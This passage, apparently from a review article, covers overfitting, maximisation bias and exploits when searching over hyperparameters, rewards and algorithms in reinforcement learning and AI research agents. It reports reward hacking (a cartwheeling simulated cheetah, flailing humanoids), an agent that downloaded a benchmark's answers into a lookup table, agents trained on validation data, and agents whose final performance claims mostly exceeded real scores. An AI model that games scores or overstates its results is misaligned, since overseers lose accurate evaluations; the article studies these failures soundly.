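Tuning on too few seeds can also change which algorithm appears best. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 repetitions of a study that chose hyperparameters on two of six environments and then compared algorithms on all six. Although the final comparison always used 250 seeds, the conclusions varied more when the study tuned on three seeds than when it tuned on 100.

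### Gains that hold in only one environment

Researchers often tune an algorithm separately for each environment and report the average of the best scores. In 2024, Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of such an average depends on the separate tuning. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

(average over environments of the best score there) − (best average score of any single configuration)

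Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning separately for each environment gives an average score of 0.85, while using either one in both environments gives 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

The experiments covered PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and six variants of it on five simulated walking and swimming robots. Each algorithm was run on each robot with 625 configurations and 200 seeds per configuration, for a total of more than 4.3 million training runs. Three of the variants rescale the algorithm's estimates of how good each action was, and all three raised both the separately tuned score and sensitivity. For two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the score did, so the best single configuration did slightly worse than it did with standard PPO.

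A separately tuned configuration does perform better in its own environment. Each score is an average over up to 200 seeds, so the gain does not come from overfitting to particular seeds. But a benchmark usually stands for a wider class of tasks, and a gain that disappears on a slightly different robot is weak evidence about that class. When a benchmark is used that way, sensitivity is closer to a validity gap than to a sampling gap, although Adkins and colleagues did not test their configurations on new environments.

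### Whether research agents' gains fit into a short prompt

An experimenter can restart an AI research agent with no memory of its earlier work. Bertran and colleagues used this to test Arora and Zhang's idea that successful models overfit little because they have short descriptions. The experiment involved three agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus:

1. An *explorer* edited training code, trained models and saw a validation score for each, for up to several hundred rounds.
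2. A *compressor* read the explorer's logs and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens describing the strategy.
3. A *reproducer* received the prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code.

Someone who reproduces the work should see the same gain if it comes from a better method, but not if it comes from chance features of the validation set.

The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling text from Wikipedia. The experimenters kept a holdout that no agent could query. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout all eight tasks, which is the most direct evidence that the sampling gap was small.

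The explorers set a new best validation score 41 times. At 38 of these checkpoints, a reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and doubling the prompt to 64 tokens did not change the number of failures. In a separate test, an explorer's language model differed from the defaults in about 30 ways. Reproducers matched it with 16-token prompts but did much worse with 8-token prompts, which left out essentials such as the batch size.

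The 5% threshold is generous. On the census data, the best models reached about 82% accuracy, and reproducers with a blank prompt came within 5% of that, at 79%. The count of 38 therefore overstates how much the prompts achieved on the easier tasks. Better evidence of the prompts' effect is that reproducers with blank prompts scored roughly the same as the explorer's first attempt, while the scores of those with short prompts followed its later progress.

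Bertran and colleagues then repeated the search with explorers that learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of those that saw full scores, so an evaluator could have withheld the exact scores with little or no loss in performance. In the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which is within the confidence limits that one-bit feedback guarantees.

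Luck can accumulate even when each test gives only one bit of feedback. In the earlier example of forty useless design changes, the team also used each test only to decide whether to keep or revert a change, and its score still rose by 23 points. That team had fifty seeds, whereas the validation sets here had at least 5,000 examples.

### Forcing agents to overfit

The explorers had hardly overfitted, so Bertran and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the compression test would detect overfitting. They told new explorers that their only goal was to maximise the validation score, and let them read the validation examples and labels. For five tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and on some they added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data.

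Of the 102 checkpoints in these runs, 38 counted as overfitted because their validation scores were more than 10% better than their holdout scores. The reproducers now received up to 128 tokens. The test flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. It flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

That is a good result, but overfitting was very common in this experiment. If only 1% of checkpoints were overfitted, the same false-alarm rate of about 9% would make roughly nine in ten alarms false.

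The design also made detection easier than it would be in normal use. "Train on the validation set as well" takes only a few tokens, but the reproducers could not follow that advice because they had no validation set and had been instructed to ignore any mention of it. Their failure therefore shows that the gain depended on access to the data, not that the strategy took many words to describe. Training on the test examples is also leakage, which differs from the slow buildup of lucky gains through selection on scores. The experiment did not induce that buildup, so it gives no detection rate for it.

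### Why an exploit could pass the compression test

Throwing the parcel can be described in as few words as a legitimate strategy. The prompt "lower the collision penalty and reward crossing the line" might be enough for the reproducer to train another policy that throws. The reproducer would need access to the simulator, which would contain the same flaw. Its policy would therefore score as high as the explorer's, and the test would not detect the exploit.

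The compression test compares two scores from the same scorer, so it can detect a sampling gap but not a validity gap. In the experiment, the explorers exploited validation data that the reproducers did not have, but if a simulator had exploitable flaws, both groups would have access to them.

Some exploits might still fail the test. If only one training run in 200 finds an exploit, and the prompt describes neither the trick nor a setting that makes it common, the reproducer will probably end up with an honest policy and a lower score. The alarm would then be a good reason to watch the original policy. But a long search is most likely to select exploits that training finds easily, and these are also the easiest to reproduce. Bertran and colleagues did not test their method on a simulator, so it is unknown how often exploits would pass.

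### Agents that choose their own tests

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided what the search was scored on. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, left this to the agents. In their Gauntlet protocol, a coding agent receives the description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file. It writes a program that plays the game without further help from a language model, and it decides for itself what to test and when to stop. The games include an unpublished dungeon game, StarCraft II and a version of Civilization. The agent knows the final exam will use unseen instances of the game, but not which ones.

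Huang and Xiao saved about 5,000 versions of these programs and scored them on the hidden exam, which for the dungeon game consists of 80 seeds. For 527 programs, they could compare the agents' own measurements with the exam scores. They grouped these programs by model and settings, and the typical measurement was too high in ten groups and too low in ten. The errors ranged from 24 points too low to 19 points too high, mainly because some agents had picked harder or easier seeds than the exam's. The measurements did not show the consistent upward bias that one would expect from repeated selection on the same seeds.

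Of the agents' 21 final claims about how well the finished program would do, 18 exceeded its exam score. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent ended, the last round of tests used only seeds that the agent had already used. For most models, this last round usually repeated an earlier test on an unchanged program. An agent that stops after a good result on familiar seeds will tend to report a score inflated by luck, even if its measurements are fair on average.

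New tests were even rarer in the slower games, where one full trial can take hours. Five of sixteen Civilization sessions with Claude Fable 5, and five of six with GPT-5.6-sol, ended without a full-length test of the finished program on a new instance.

The saved versions also provide a measure of maximisation bias. In the dungeon game, picking each session's best version by its exam score seemed to improve on the final version by 0.05 on the exam's scale. When Huang and Xiao picked the version using half of the seeds and scored it on the other half, the typical improvement fell to 0.01, so most of the apparent gain was luck.

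### Giving the agents fresh tests

All these comparisons show that scores on reused tests can mislead. Huang and Xiao also tested whether reuse makes the finished programs worse. They paused a session in the dungeon game at a set point and continued it twice from the same state. One continuation kept the test seeds the agent had been using, and the other got new seeds from the same source. The agent could not tell which seeds it had.

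With Claude Fable 5, they began twelve such pairs and completed nine. In all nine, the continuation with new seeds produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 points on the hidden exam (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). If new seeds made no difference, nine wins out of nine would happen about once in 500 tries. The three unfinished pairs weaken this evidence somewhat, because if all three had gone the other way, the result would have been nine wins in twelve, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time.

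Two repetitions with other models showed no effect. With Claude Opus 5, the programs already cleared nearly all the exam seeds at the pause, so they had little room to improve. With Claude Sonnet 5, the programs had plenty of room to improve, but in several continuations the agent never ran the tests it was offered. Huang and Xiao conclude that fresh tests help when a program can still improve and the agent uses them. This conclusion is sensible, but they reached it after seeing the results, and only the Fable 5 experiment directly supports it.

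The Fable 5 result is still useful because, unlike in most of the other studies, only the test seeds differed between the two continuations. Reusing seeds apparently led the agent towards changes that did not help on new seeds, which is the harm that overtuning measures. Using new seeds reduced this sampling problem.

### Noisy and faulty scores

Researchers who let agents work on Kaggle competitions for a day or more had noticed that results on the hidden test peaked early and then declined, which they attributed to overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected instead that the scores used to compare candidates were unreliable. In the earlier systems, each agent chose its own data split, wrote its own scoring code and reported the result, so a candidate could take the lead because of an easy split or a mistake in the code.

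They ran their system on 30 competitions in two ways. In one, the agents scored themselves as before. In the other, the experimenters fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels and computed every score outside the agent's control. The search used one tenth of the labelled data as its guide, and another tenth served only to choose the final candidate. The results are average positions on the competitions' leaderboards, where 100 is first place:

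| Hours of search | Agents score themselves | Fixed, hidden scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Self-scoring agents made no progress after the first day, while the others kept improving. The difference is 15 points after 24 hours and nearly 20 after 72. (The text of the paper gives 13.0 and 18.4.)

To check for overfitting to the fixed data, Hambardzumyan and colleagues then chose the final candidate by its score on the tenth of the data that had guided the search, instead of its score on the untouched tenth. This made almost no difference, and test results still rose throughout. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the validation data, caused the earlier decline.

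Part of the disagreement is over whether to call it overfitting when a candidate wins because of an easy split. Either way, the candidate has a sampling gap. The experiment makes it unlikely that luck built up through repeated use of one fixed set, as it does in the majority-vote attack. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of fixed splits from that of correct scoring code. The results on new splits in ordinary tuning suggest that changing splits need not do much harm when the scoring code is sound, so mistakes in the code may explain a good part of the difference.

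One such mistake occurred in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. An agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text labels but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of zero whatever the predictions were, so the search recorded a perfect score for an unremarkable model.

This is an exploit by the definition used here, even though nothing suggests that the agent intended it. It also fits the simplest model of selection, in which an exploit beats every honest candidate, because no honest model can have an error below zero. More validation examples would not have helped, since the function would have returned zero for them too. The gap came from an invalid measurement, and independent scoring code closed it.

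Independent scoring did not stop every shortcut. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code of every solution and found that only six of the 11 used sound methods. In one task, a set of questions about financial reports, the experiment hid the test labels, but an agent downloaded the original dataset from the internet, found the answers and built a lookup table. The agent scored 100%, against a published best of 78%.

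The lookup table could not have contained answers to new questions, so testing on them would have exposed it. By strict definition, then, this was a sampling gap caused by leakage. The compression test might have failed to detect it, because "Download the dataset and look up the answers" is a short prompt that a reproducer with internet access could have followed.

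## Experiments on searching over rewards and algorithm designs

An outer loop can search over rewards and training algorithms as well as hyperparameters. In a search over rewards, the inner loop maximises the *training reward*, and the outer loop uses a separate score to decide which reward to keep. If a policy exploits a flaw in the training reward and the score is sound, the policy will score low, and the search will probably drop that reward. If the flaw is in the score, the search will tend to keep the policies that exploit it.

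### Rewards that suit only one setup

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied reward search on a task with a known true metric. The task, Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with a 10% chance at each step. The true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

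A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every fed step and 0 for every hungry step reproduces the true metric. Practitioners often add *shaping*, extra reward for behaviour they expect to help, such as drinking when thirsty. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best.

Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true metric, summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the training algorithm, either the learning rate or the discount factor (which controls how much later rewards count), and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards written by hand, the correlations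 between rankings from four different training algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

With one reward, agents were fed for an average of 47 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 6 when it was 0.99. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* to a setup if it beats another reward in that setup but loses to it over a wider range of setups.

The rankings disagree partly by chance, because ten agents per reward is a small sample. The reward that ranked first with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged 44 fed steps over 1,000 new runs in the same setup, fewer than the 54 averaged by the winner from another setup. Another reward had given 46 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. In 30 new runs with each, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference shrank, as expected for a pair picked because it was extreme, but remained large. Reward overfitting is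 therefore real, though the low correlations probably make it look more common than it is.

A team that only needs a good policy can keep the setup that suits its reward. Overfitting is a bigger problem when researchers compare algorithms. If the inventor of an algorithm has tuned the reward to it, a competing algorithm trained with the same reward may look worse than it is. The same problem arises when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it mattered.

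### Thirty practitioners and a reward for drinking

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task within an hour. Participants could see the true metric as each agent trained, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. Each participant tried about four different rewards.

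Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) counted as having overfitted. One of them had tried a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 28 steps per episode, but submitted another with which the agents almost never ate.

The criterion behind the 68% is loose. A participant met it if any rejected reward beat the submitted one by four fed steps per episode with any of three standard algorithms. Each participant had about three rejected rewards, which allowed roughly nine comparisons. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) met the criterion. Neither measure used the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of them may have chosen a poor reward rather than one overfitted to their own setup.

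A more basic problem was that 16 of the 30 submitted rewards did not describe the task. In at least some layouts, the policy that earned the most reward did worse on the true metric than the best possible policy. One participant submitted this reward:

| State of the agent | True metric | Submitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
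| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

The numbers look sensible one at a time, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study:

1. The agent walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty. Nine steps at 0.3 earn 2.7.
2. It eats until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average. Nine steps at 1.0 and one at −0.35 earn 8.65.
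3. It walks back to the water, hungry and thirsty. Nine steps at −1.0 cost 9.

The trip earns 2.35 in 28 steps, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The trip was also lucky, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food. The trip scores 10 on the true metric, and drinking scores 0.

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

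The drinking policy scores zero on the true metric, so an outer loop that used this metric should reject the reward that produces it. This works only if training finds the drinking policy and the tests include layouts where drinking earns more reward. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 were valid in the easiest layout and 14 in the hardest. Each new agent got one of twelve layouts at random, so a participant who trained a handful of agents could easily miss the hard ones. The metric itself was sound, so testing on more layouts would have helped.

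In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had used trial and error to refine their latest reward. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to close it. These are recollections of single projects, but they suggest that such loopholes are fairly common in ordinary work.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found reward shaping in at least 13 of 19 publications on self-driving cars. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They advise designers to use an agent's observed behaviour only for improving how the reward measures outcomes or for tuning a separate shaping reward. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn,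 which keeps designers from unknowingly using the tuned reward as the measure of success.

### Language models that write rewards

Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published methods for automatic reward design in a common framework. In most of them, a language model reads a task description and writes several rewards as code. The method then trains a policy with each reward, evaluates the policies, picks the best reward and sends the results back to the model, which revises that reward.

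In one round of Eureka, a language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. The best of the eight resulting policies succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the model how that reward's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then adjusted the terms.

Some methods rank the policies by the benchmark's own measures. Others have no access to these measures and instead use a model that can interpret images to judge frames from a video of each policy.

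The experimenters also ran an outer loop around these methods, starting from RDA, a method of the second kind. They tried 24 configurations of it on four robot-arm tasks, mostly changing one design choice at a time. No configuration used the benchmark score during its own search for rewards, but the experimenters used that score to compare configurations. They stopped when the 24th raised average task success by 0.21 over RDA on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). The other 23 ranged from 0.17 below RDA to 0.15 above it.

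Some of that gain could have been luck. Each configuration ran with only three to seven seeds per task, which left error margins so wide that the best of 24 useless changes would typically appear about 0.1 better. The experimenters therefore compared the new method, ERA-U, with six published ones on 21 tasks, some with simulated walking robots and others with robots that assist patients. They also tested a variant, ERA-S, which ranks policies by the benchmark's own measures and had no further tuning. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when they excluded the four tuning tasks and when they excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development.

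This is good evidence that a short search can find improvements that carry over to new tasks. But the new tasks still used the benchmarks' own scorers, so the comparison could not show whether high-scoring policies behaved as intended.

Revising the rewards further did not generally bring them closer to the *reference reward*, which comes with each task and was not given to the language model. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance from the reference rose slightly for all four methods tested. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies either. Designers therefore can't assume that a revised reward describes the task more accurately just because the policy scores higher.

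### High scores for strange movements

Two of the experimenters watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved naturally. Their completion ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score for the robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for the assistive robots (0.36) and the humanoid robots (0.26).

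The humanoid robots had to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies for these two tasks, 9 scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs as they moved. The finer ratings are uncertain because there were only two raters, both of whom had worked on the study. On the few clips that both rated for naturalness, their ratings correlated at 0.54. But they gave the humanoids the lowest possible rating in 70 of 73 cases.

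Nearly all the humanoid policies looked unnatural, including those with low scores, so the ratings of the nine policies provide no evidence that choosing high scorers made unnatural movement more common. They do show that a policy can score high on these tasks without walking or crawling normally.

To rule out a peculiarity of the training algorithm as the cause, the experimenters wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies, so the reward was at fault. A search that ranks policies by such a reward can rank rocking as highly as walking.

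In one of the assistive tasks, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. However, it scored poorly on a separate measure of what patients prefer.

Replacing the reference reward with an AI judge might not help. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was about as accurate as the human raters on low-scoring policies. On high-scoring ones, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. An outer loop mostly chooses between high-scoring policies, so it relies on the judge where the judge is least accurate. The judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid whether the robot had done the task, a problem people noticed when they looked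 at the videos.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger search will widen the difference between score and naturalness unless the search also optimises for naturalness. That is plausible, but the study did not measure naturalness at different amounts of search, so it did not test the prediction.

### Adaptive search and random search

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) compared an adaptive search over rewards with a random one. Metoyer published the plan and the statistical tests before running either search. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent must find keys, open doors and pick up objects.

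Each reward in the search gives the agent four artificial needs, for seeing something new, picking an object up, putting one down, and opening or closing a door. Every need *h* starts at 0.5 and can vary between 0 and 1. The matching event lowers it, and in some rewards it grows back over time. The total drive is

*V* = *w*₁*h*₁² + *w*₂*h*₂² + *w*₃*h*₃² + *w*₄*h*₄²

and at each step the agent receives the amount by which *V* has fallen, in addition to the reward for solving the task. The search chooses twelve numbers: for each need, its weight *w*, how much an event lowers it, and how fast it grows back.

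The adaptive method, CMA-ES, tried 120 rewards in 12 generations of ten, concentrating each generation around the best results so far. The random search also tried 120. Each reward's score was the agent's success rate on two tasks, averaged over the whole of training, with three seeds per task. Metoyer then retested the top three rewards from each search on ten fresh seeds per task:

| Search | Score during the search | Score on fresh seeds |
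|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| Adaptive | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| Adaptive | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

On fresh seeds, the scores of all three adaptive finalists fell and those of all three random finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. Maximisation bias can explain the falls, but it should also have lowered the random finalists' scores, since they too were the best of 120. The fresh seeds may have been easier than the search seeds. If so, the adaptive finalists' search scores were inflated by even more than the table suggests. Metoyer mentions both explanations but tested neither.

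Adaptive reuse of seeds is unlikely to explain the drops, because each generation had its own seeds. With only one search of each kind, the result does not show that adaptive search generally overfits more.

A final evaluation of the best reward from each search, with 20 new seeds per task, corrected most of the error. The two rewards showed no clear difference on the two original tasks. On a third task, which was not used in the search, agents had an average success rate of 0.457 with the adaptive search's reward, 0.298 with the random search's reward, and 0.004 with the task reward alone. The adaptive search had therefore found a reward that was useful beyond the original tasks, although one new task is a narrow test. A reward that Metoyer designed by hand reached 0.768, but it included information about which key and door events mattered on this task.

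### A shortcut that the search never met

Metoyer then gave the agents a free action that sets all four needs to zero. Under the reward from the adaptive search, an agent normally receives 0.16 for its first pickup of an episode, 0.24 for first putting an object down, 0.10 for opening its first door and 0.14 for a new view at the start. Resetting the needs at the start gives all four rewards at once, a total of 0.64, which is also the most these needs can give over a whole episode. Only the need for new views grows back, so after a reset the agent gets no extra reward for picking things up or opening doors, which are the steps that lead to a solution.

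Agents retrained on one of the original tasks had an average success rate over training of 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 training runs without the reset ended with the task solved, compared with 4 of 20 with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone had averaged 0.286 on other seeds, so with the reset, the extra reward was probably worse than no extra reward.

The reset did not exist during the search, so the search could not have selected policies that used it. The experiment therefore shows that selection did not protect against an exploit that was absent during the search, not that selection favours exploits.

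If the reset had been available, the search would probably have rejected this reward, because the search scored rewards by task success and the agents that used the reset mostly failed. Metoyer therefore recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. This works only when the exploit lowers the score, and a reset that also made the task appear solved would have raised it.

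The search may still have made the reward more vulnerable by accident. A reset at the start yields a quarter of the sum of the four weights, and rewards with positive weights for picking things up and opening doors, which increase that sum, tended to do better in the search. Under the random search's winning reward, however, a reset would yield only 0.17. Metoyer did not retrain with that reward and the reset, so it is unknown whether the smaller yield would have done less damage.

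### Algorithms that depend on the simulator

Researchers also search over training algorithms, and an algorithm can score well because it relies on something that only a simulator offers. Vandergrift and colleagues distinguish between two reasons for using a simulator. Some researchers want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the best player of a game. Others use it as a stand-in for a real system, such as a water treatment plant, where the agent will have to learn while operating. Running many copies, moving the agent to any chosen state, or trying several actions from the same state makes sense in the first case. A method that needs these abilities can't be used unchanged in the second, because there is only one plant and it can't be returned to an earlier state at will.

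Another such ability is discarding bad hyperparameters without penalty, as in their Rainbow example. That example was only a thought exercise, but they also ran four small experiments.

PQN, an algorithm known for its speed, learned a simple video game using 128 copies of the game in parallel. With one copy and otherwise unchanged settings, it learned more slowly and reached a lower score. Collecting more data before each update restored the score but not the speed. Some slowdown was inevitable because the comparison counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step. The experiment is meant to show this slowdown, since anyone who chose PQN for its speed would lose that advantage on a real system.

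In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO for two million steps, regularly starting episodes from random positions near the goal (resets), and then for two million more with normal starts. The resulting policy was better than the one PPO learned without resets, and it worked from the normal starting position. A team that only needs a policy for the simulator would lose performance by avoiding resets.

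In a run of 50 million steps, PPO's performance rose and then collapsed, but a saved copy of the best policy still performed well. This is a good result for someone solving the simulator, but an agent learning on a real plant would have been running the collapsed policy.

Researchers often pause training at intervals to test the policy without its random exploratory actions. Agents trained with two algorithms scored modestly higher in these tests than they had while learning. The difference could be large where a single bad exploratory action does serious damage.

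The final policies do perform the simulated task, so none of this is an exploit like that of a parcel-throwing robot. But if the score is meant to represent how well an algorithm would learn on a real system, it has a validity gap that running more seeds would not close.

Vandergrift and colleagues ask researchers to state which of the two purposes they have and to keep to its limits, and they answer five objections:

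- *The purpose is usually clear from the context.* They reply that it often isn't. The developers of Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, suggested that its abilities could help robots learn in the real world, but trained it on 64 copies of the game.
- *Solving a simulator is just the first step towards using the policy in reality.* Sometimes it is, but people also solve simulators for their own sake, for instance to discover faster ways to multiply matrices.
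- *Research should go as fast as possible and deal with the differences later.* Even then, others need to know which results depend on the simulator before they can adapt them.
- *Everyone knows that reinforcement learning works less well in reality.* Better algorithms may overcome many of the usual difficulties, such as the large amounts of data needed, but no algorithm can make copies of the real world.
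- *Any method that takes advantage of a simulator is bad science.* They reject this too, because solving simulators has produced valuable results in games and chip design.

The replies make a convincing case for clearer reporting, but the four experiments do not test whether competition on benchmarks selects for algorithms that depend on the simulator, because each compares a few setups chosen in advance. The evidence for such selection is historical. A2C introduced learning from parallel copies of Atari games in 2016, and many later algorithms adopted the idea. As researchers competed for higher scores, Go-Explore went further and returned the agent to chosen states, which some critics called cheating. This history is consistent with benchmark scores rewarding the use of abilities available only in a simulator, but parallel copies also save researchers a lot of time and might have spread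 for that reason alone.

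## Case reports of searches that found a flaw in the simulator or scorer

In these case reports, researchers ran a search for a purpose other than finding flaws, and a high score turned out to come from a flaw in the simulator or scorer. The rolling cheetah is one of the best-documented cases.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

HalfCheetah is a standard test in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many reinforcement learning researchers use. A flat, two-legged "cheetah" has to run to the right as fast as it can, and the reward is based on its forward speed. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an algorithm called PETS on this task and four others. PETS learns to predict what the simulator will do and uses the predictions to plan:

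1. In the first trial the cheetah moves at random. PETS trains a group of neural networks on the resulting data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. In later trials, a planner draws several hundred sequences of actions at each step and uses the networks to estimate how much reward each would earn. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and after a few rounds the cheetah acts on the result.
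3. A trial lasts 1,000 steps. PETS then adds the new data to the old and retrains the networks. On HalfCheetah this goes on for 300 trials.

Zhang and colleagues divided the settings into two groups. The model settings control how the networks learn, and include the learning rate. The planner settings include how many steps ahead to plan and how many sequences to draw. In the main experiments they tuned one group at a time and left the other at values chosen by a human expert. They compared four search methods:

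- *Random search* trained 40 random configurations in full.
- *Hyperband* started many configurations on short runs and continued only the best.
- *Population-based training* (PBT) trained a population of runs side by side. Every five trials it replaced the worst fifth with copies of runs from the best fifth, including their networks, data and settings, and then usually altered the copied settings slightly.
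- *PBT with backtracking* also kept a store of the best earlier versions and periodically replaced poor runs with versions from the store.

The best settings found by tuning earned about ten times the return of the expert's settings. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled repeatedly instead of running, which built up far more speed. In some runs, the speed grew until it caused a numerical overflow error in the simulator, which ended the run.

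The high scores came partly from a reward that measured speed without regard to gait, and partly from a bug in the environment that let the speed grow without limit. The overflow occurred again when Zhang and colleagues retrained PETS on five seeds with the best settings from each search, so the high scores were not all lucky results on one seed. In these new runs, the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband did best, while the changing settings from the two forms of PBT did not carry over well. Cartwheels earn too much reward on any seed, so the excess is part of the validity gap.

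### Did the search method cause the cartwheels?

When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner settings, a few runs under ordinary population-based training (PBT) learned to roll. Under PBT with backtracking, none did; the whole population learned to run fast, and most runs scored around 10,000. The top five runs under ordinary PBT with tuned model settings reached about 50,000.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how a cheetah learns to roll. It first has to stumble and fall, which lowers its score. Backtracking replaced policies that had begun to fall with earlier versions that ran well, so none kept falling long enough to turn a fall into a cartwheel. On this account, whether a search reaches an exploit depends partly on whether it keeps policies whose scores temporarily drop. Backtracking would just as readily block a legitimate technique that lowers the score before raising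 it.

The explanation is plausible, but other results in the same paper limit how far it applies. Random search has no backtracking, yet most of its runs also stayed near 10,000 when it tuned the planner settings. Backtracking also seems to have given no protection when the methods tuned the model settings. The chart of the four methods' scores in that experiment has the label "Simulation Broken" four times, apparently once for each method. When Zhang and colleagues tuned all the settings together, random search and Hyperband scored higher than PBT. The choice of settings to tune therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of search method.

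The inner loop found the gait when the planner discovered, within a run, that rolling earned more reward than running. The outer loop supplied settings under which this could happen and, under PBT, spread the results to other runs. When PBT copied only a successful run's networks and settings, and not its data, the top scores fell by 25% in the planner experiment and by 75% in the model experiment. Once one run had recorded successful cartwheels, its copies could learn from that data without having to find the gait themselves.

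Tuning also improved ordinary running. A tenfold gain to about 50,000 implies a baseline of about 5,000, so the runs that reached 10,000 by running roughly doubled the expert's result. Someone who saw only the final scores could not have known how much of the gain came from better running and how much from cartwheels.

The researchers counted the result as a success, listing among the paper's achievements an agent "so successful that it 'breaks down' the simulator". In a blog post about the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), four of them call the cartwheel "exploitative" but also take it as a sign that existing algorithms have unused potential. They add that years of competition on MuJoCo scores have left the field open to gaming, and call for new benchmarks. Their view is consistent if the goal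 is to move a simulated body as fast as possible, but the result is a failure for anyone who wants a controller for a real running robot.

### A scheduler that read the future

Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, compared three systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. Their own system, RoboPhD, holds tournaments between programs. GEPA keeps every program that scores best on at least one validation example. The third system, adapted from Karpathy's autoresearch, works on one program in a single long session and keeps each change that improves the validation score.

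One task was to finish a cloud computing job by a deadline at the lowest cost. At each step, the program could rent a cheap machine that the provider might take back at any moment, rent an expensive one that was always available, or wait. The simulator replayed records of when cheap machines were available, and the score was the negative of the cost in dollars.

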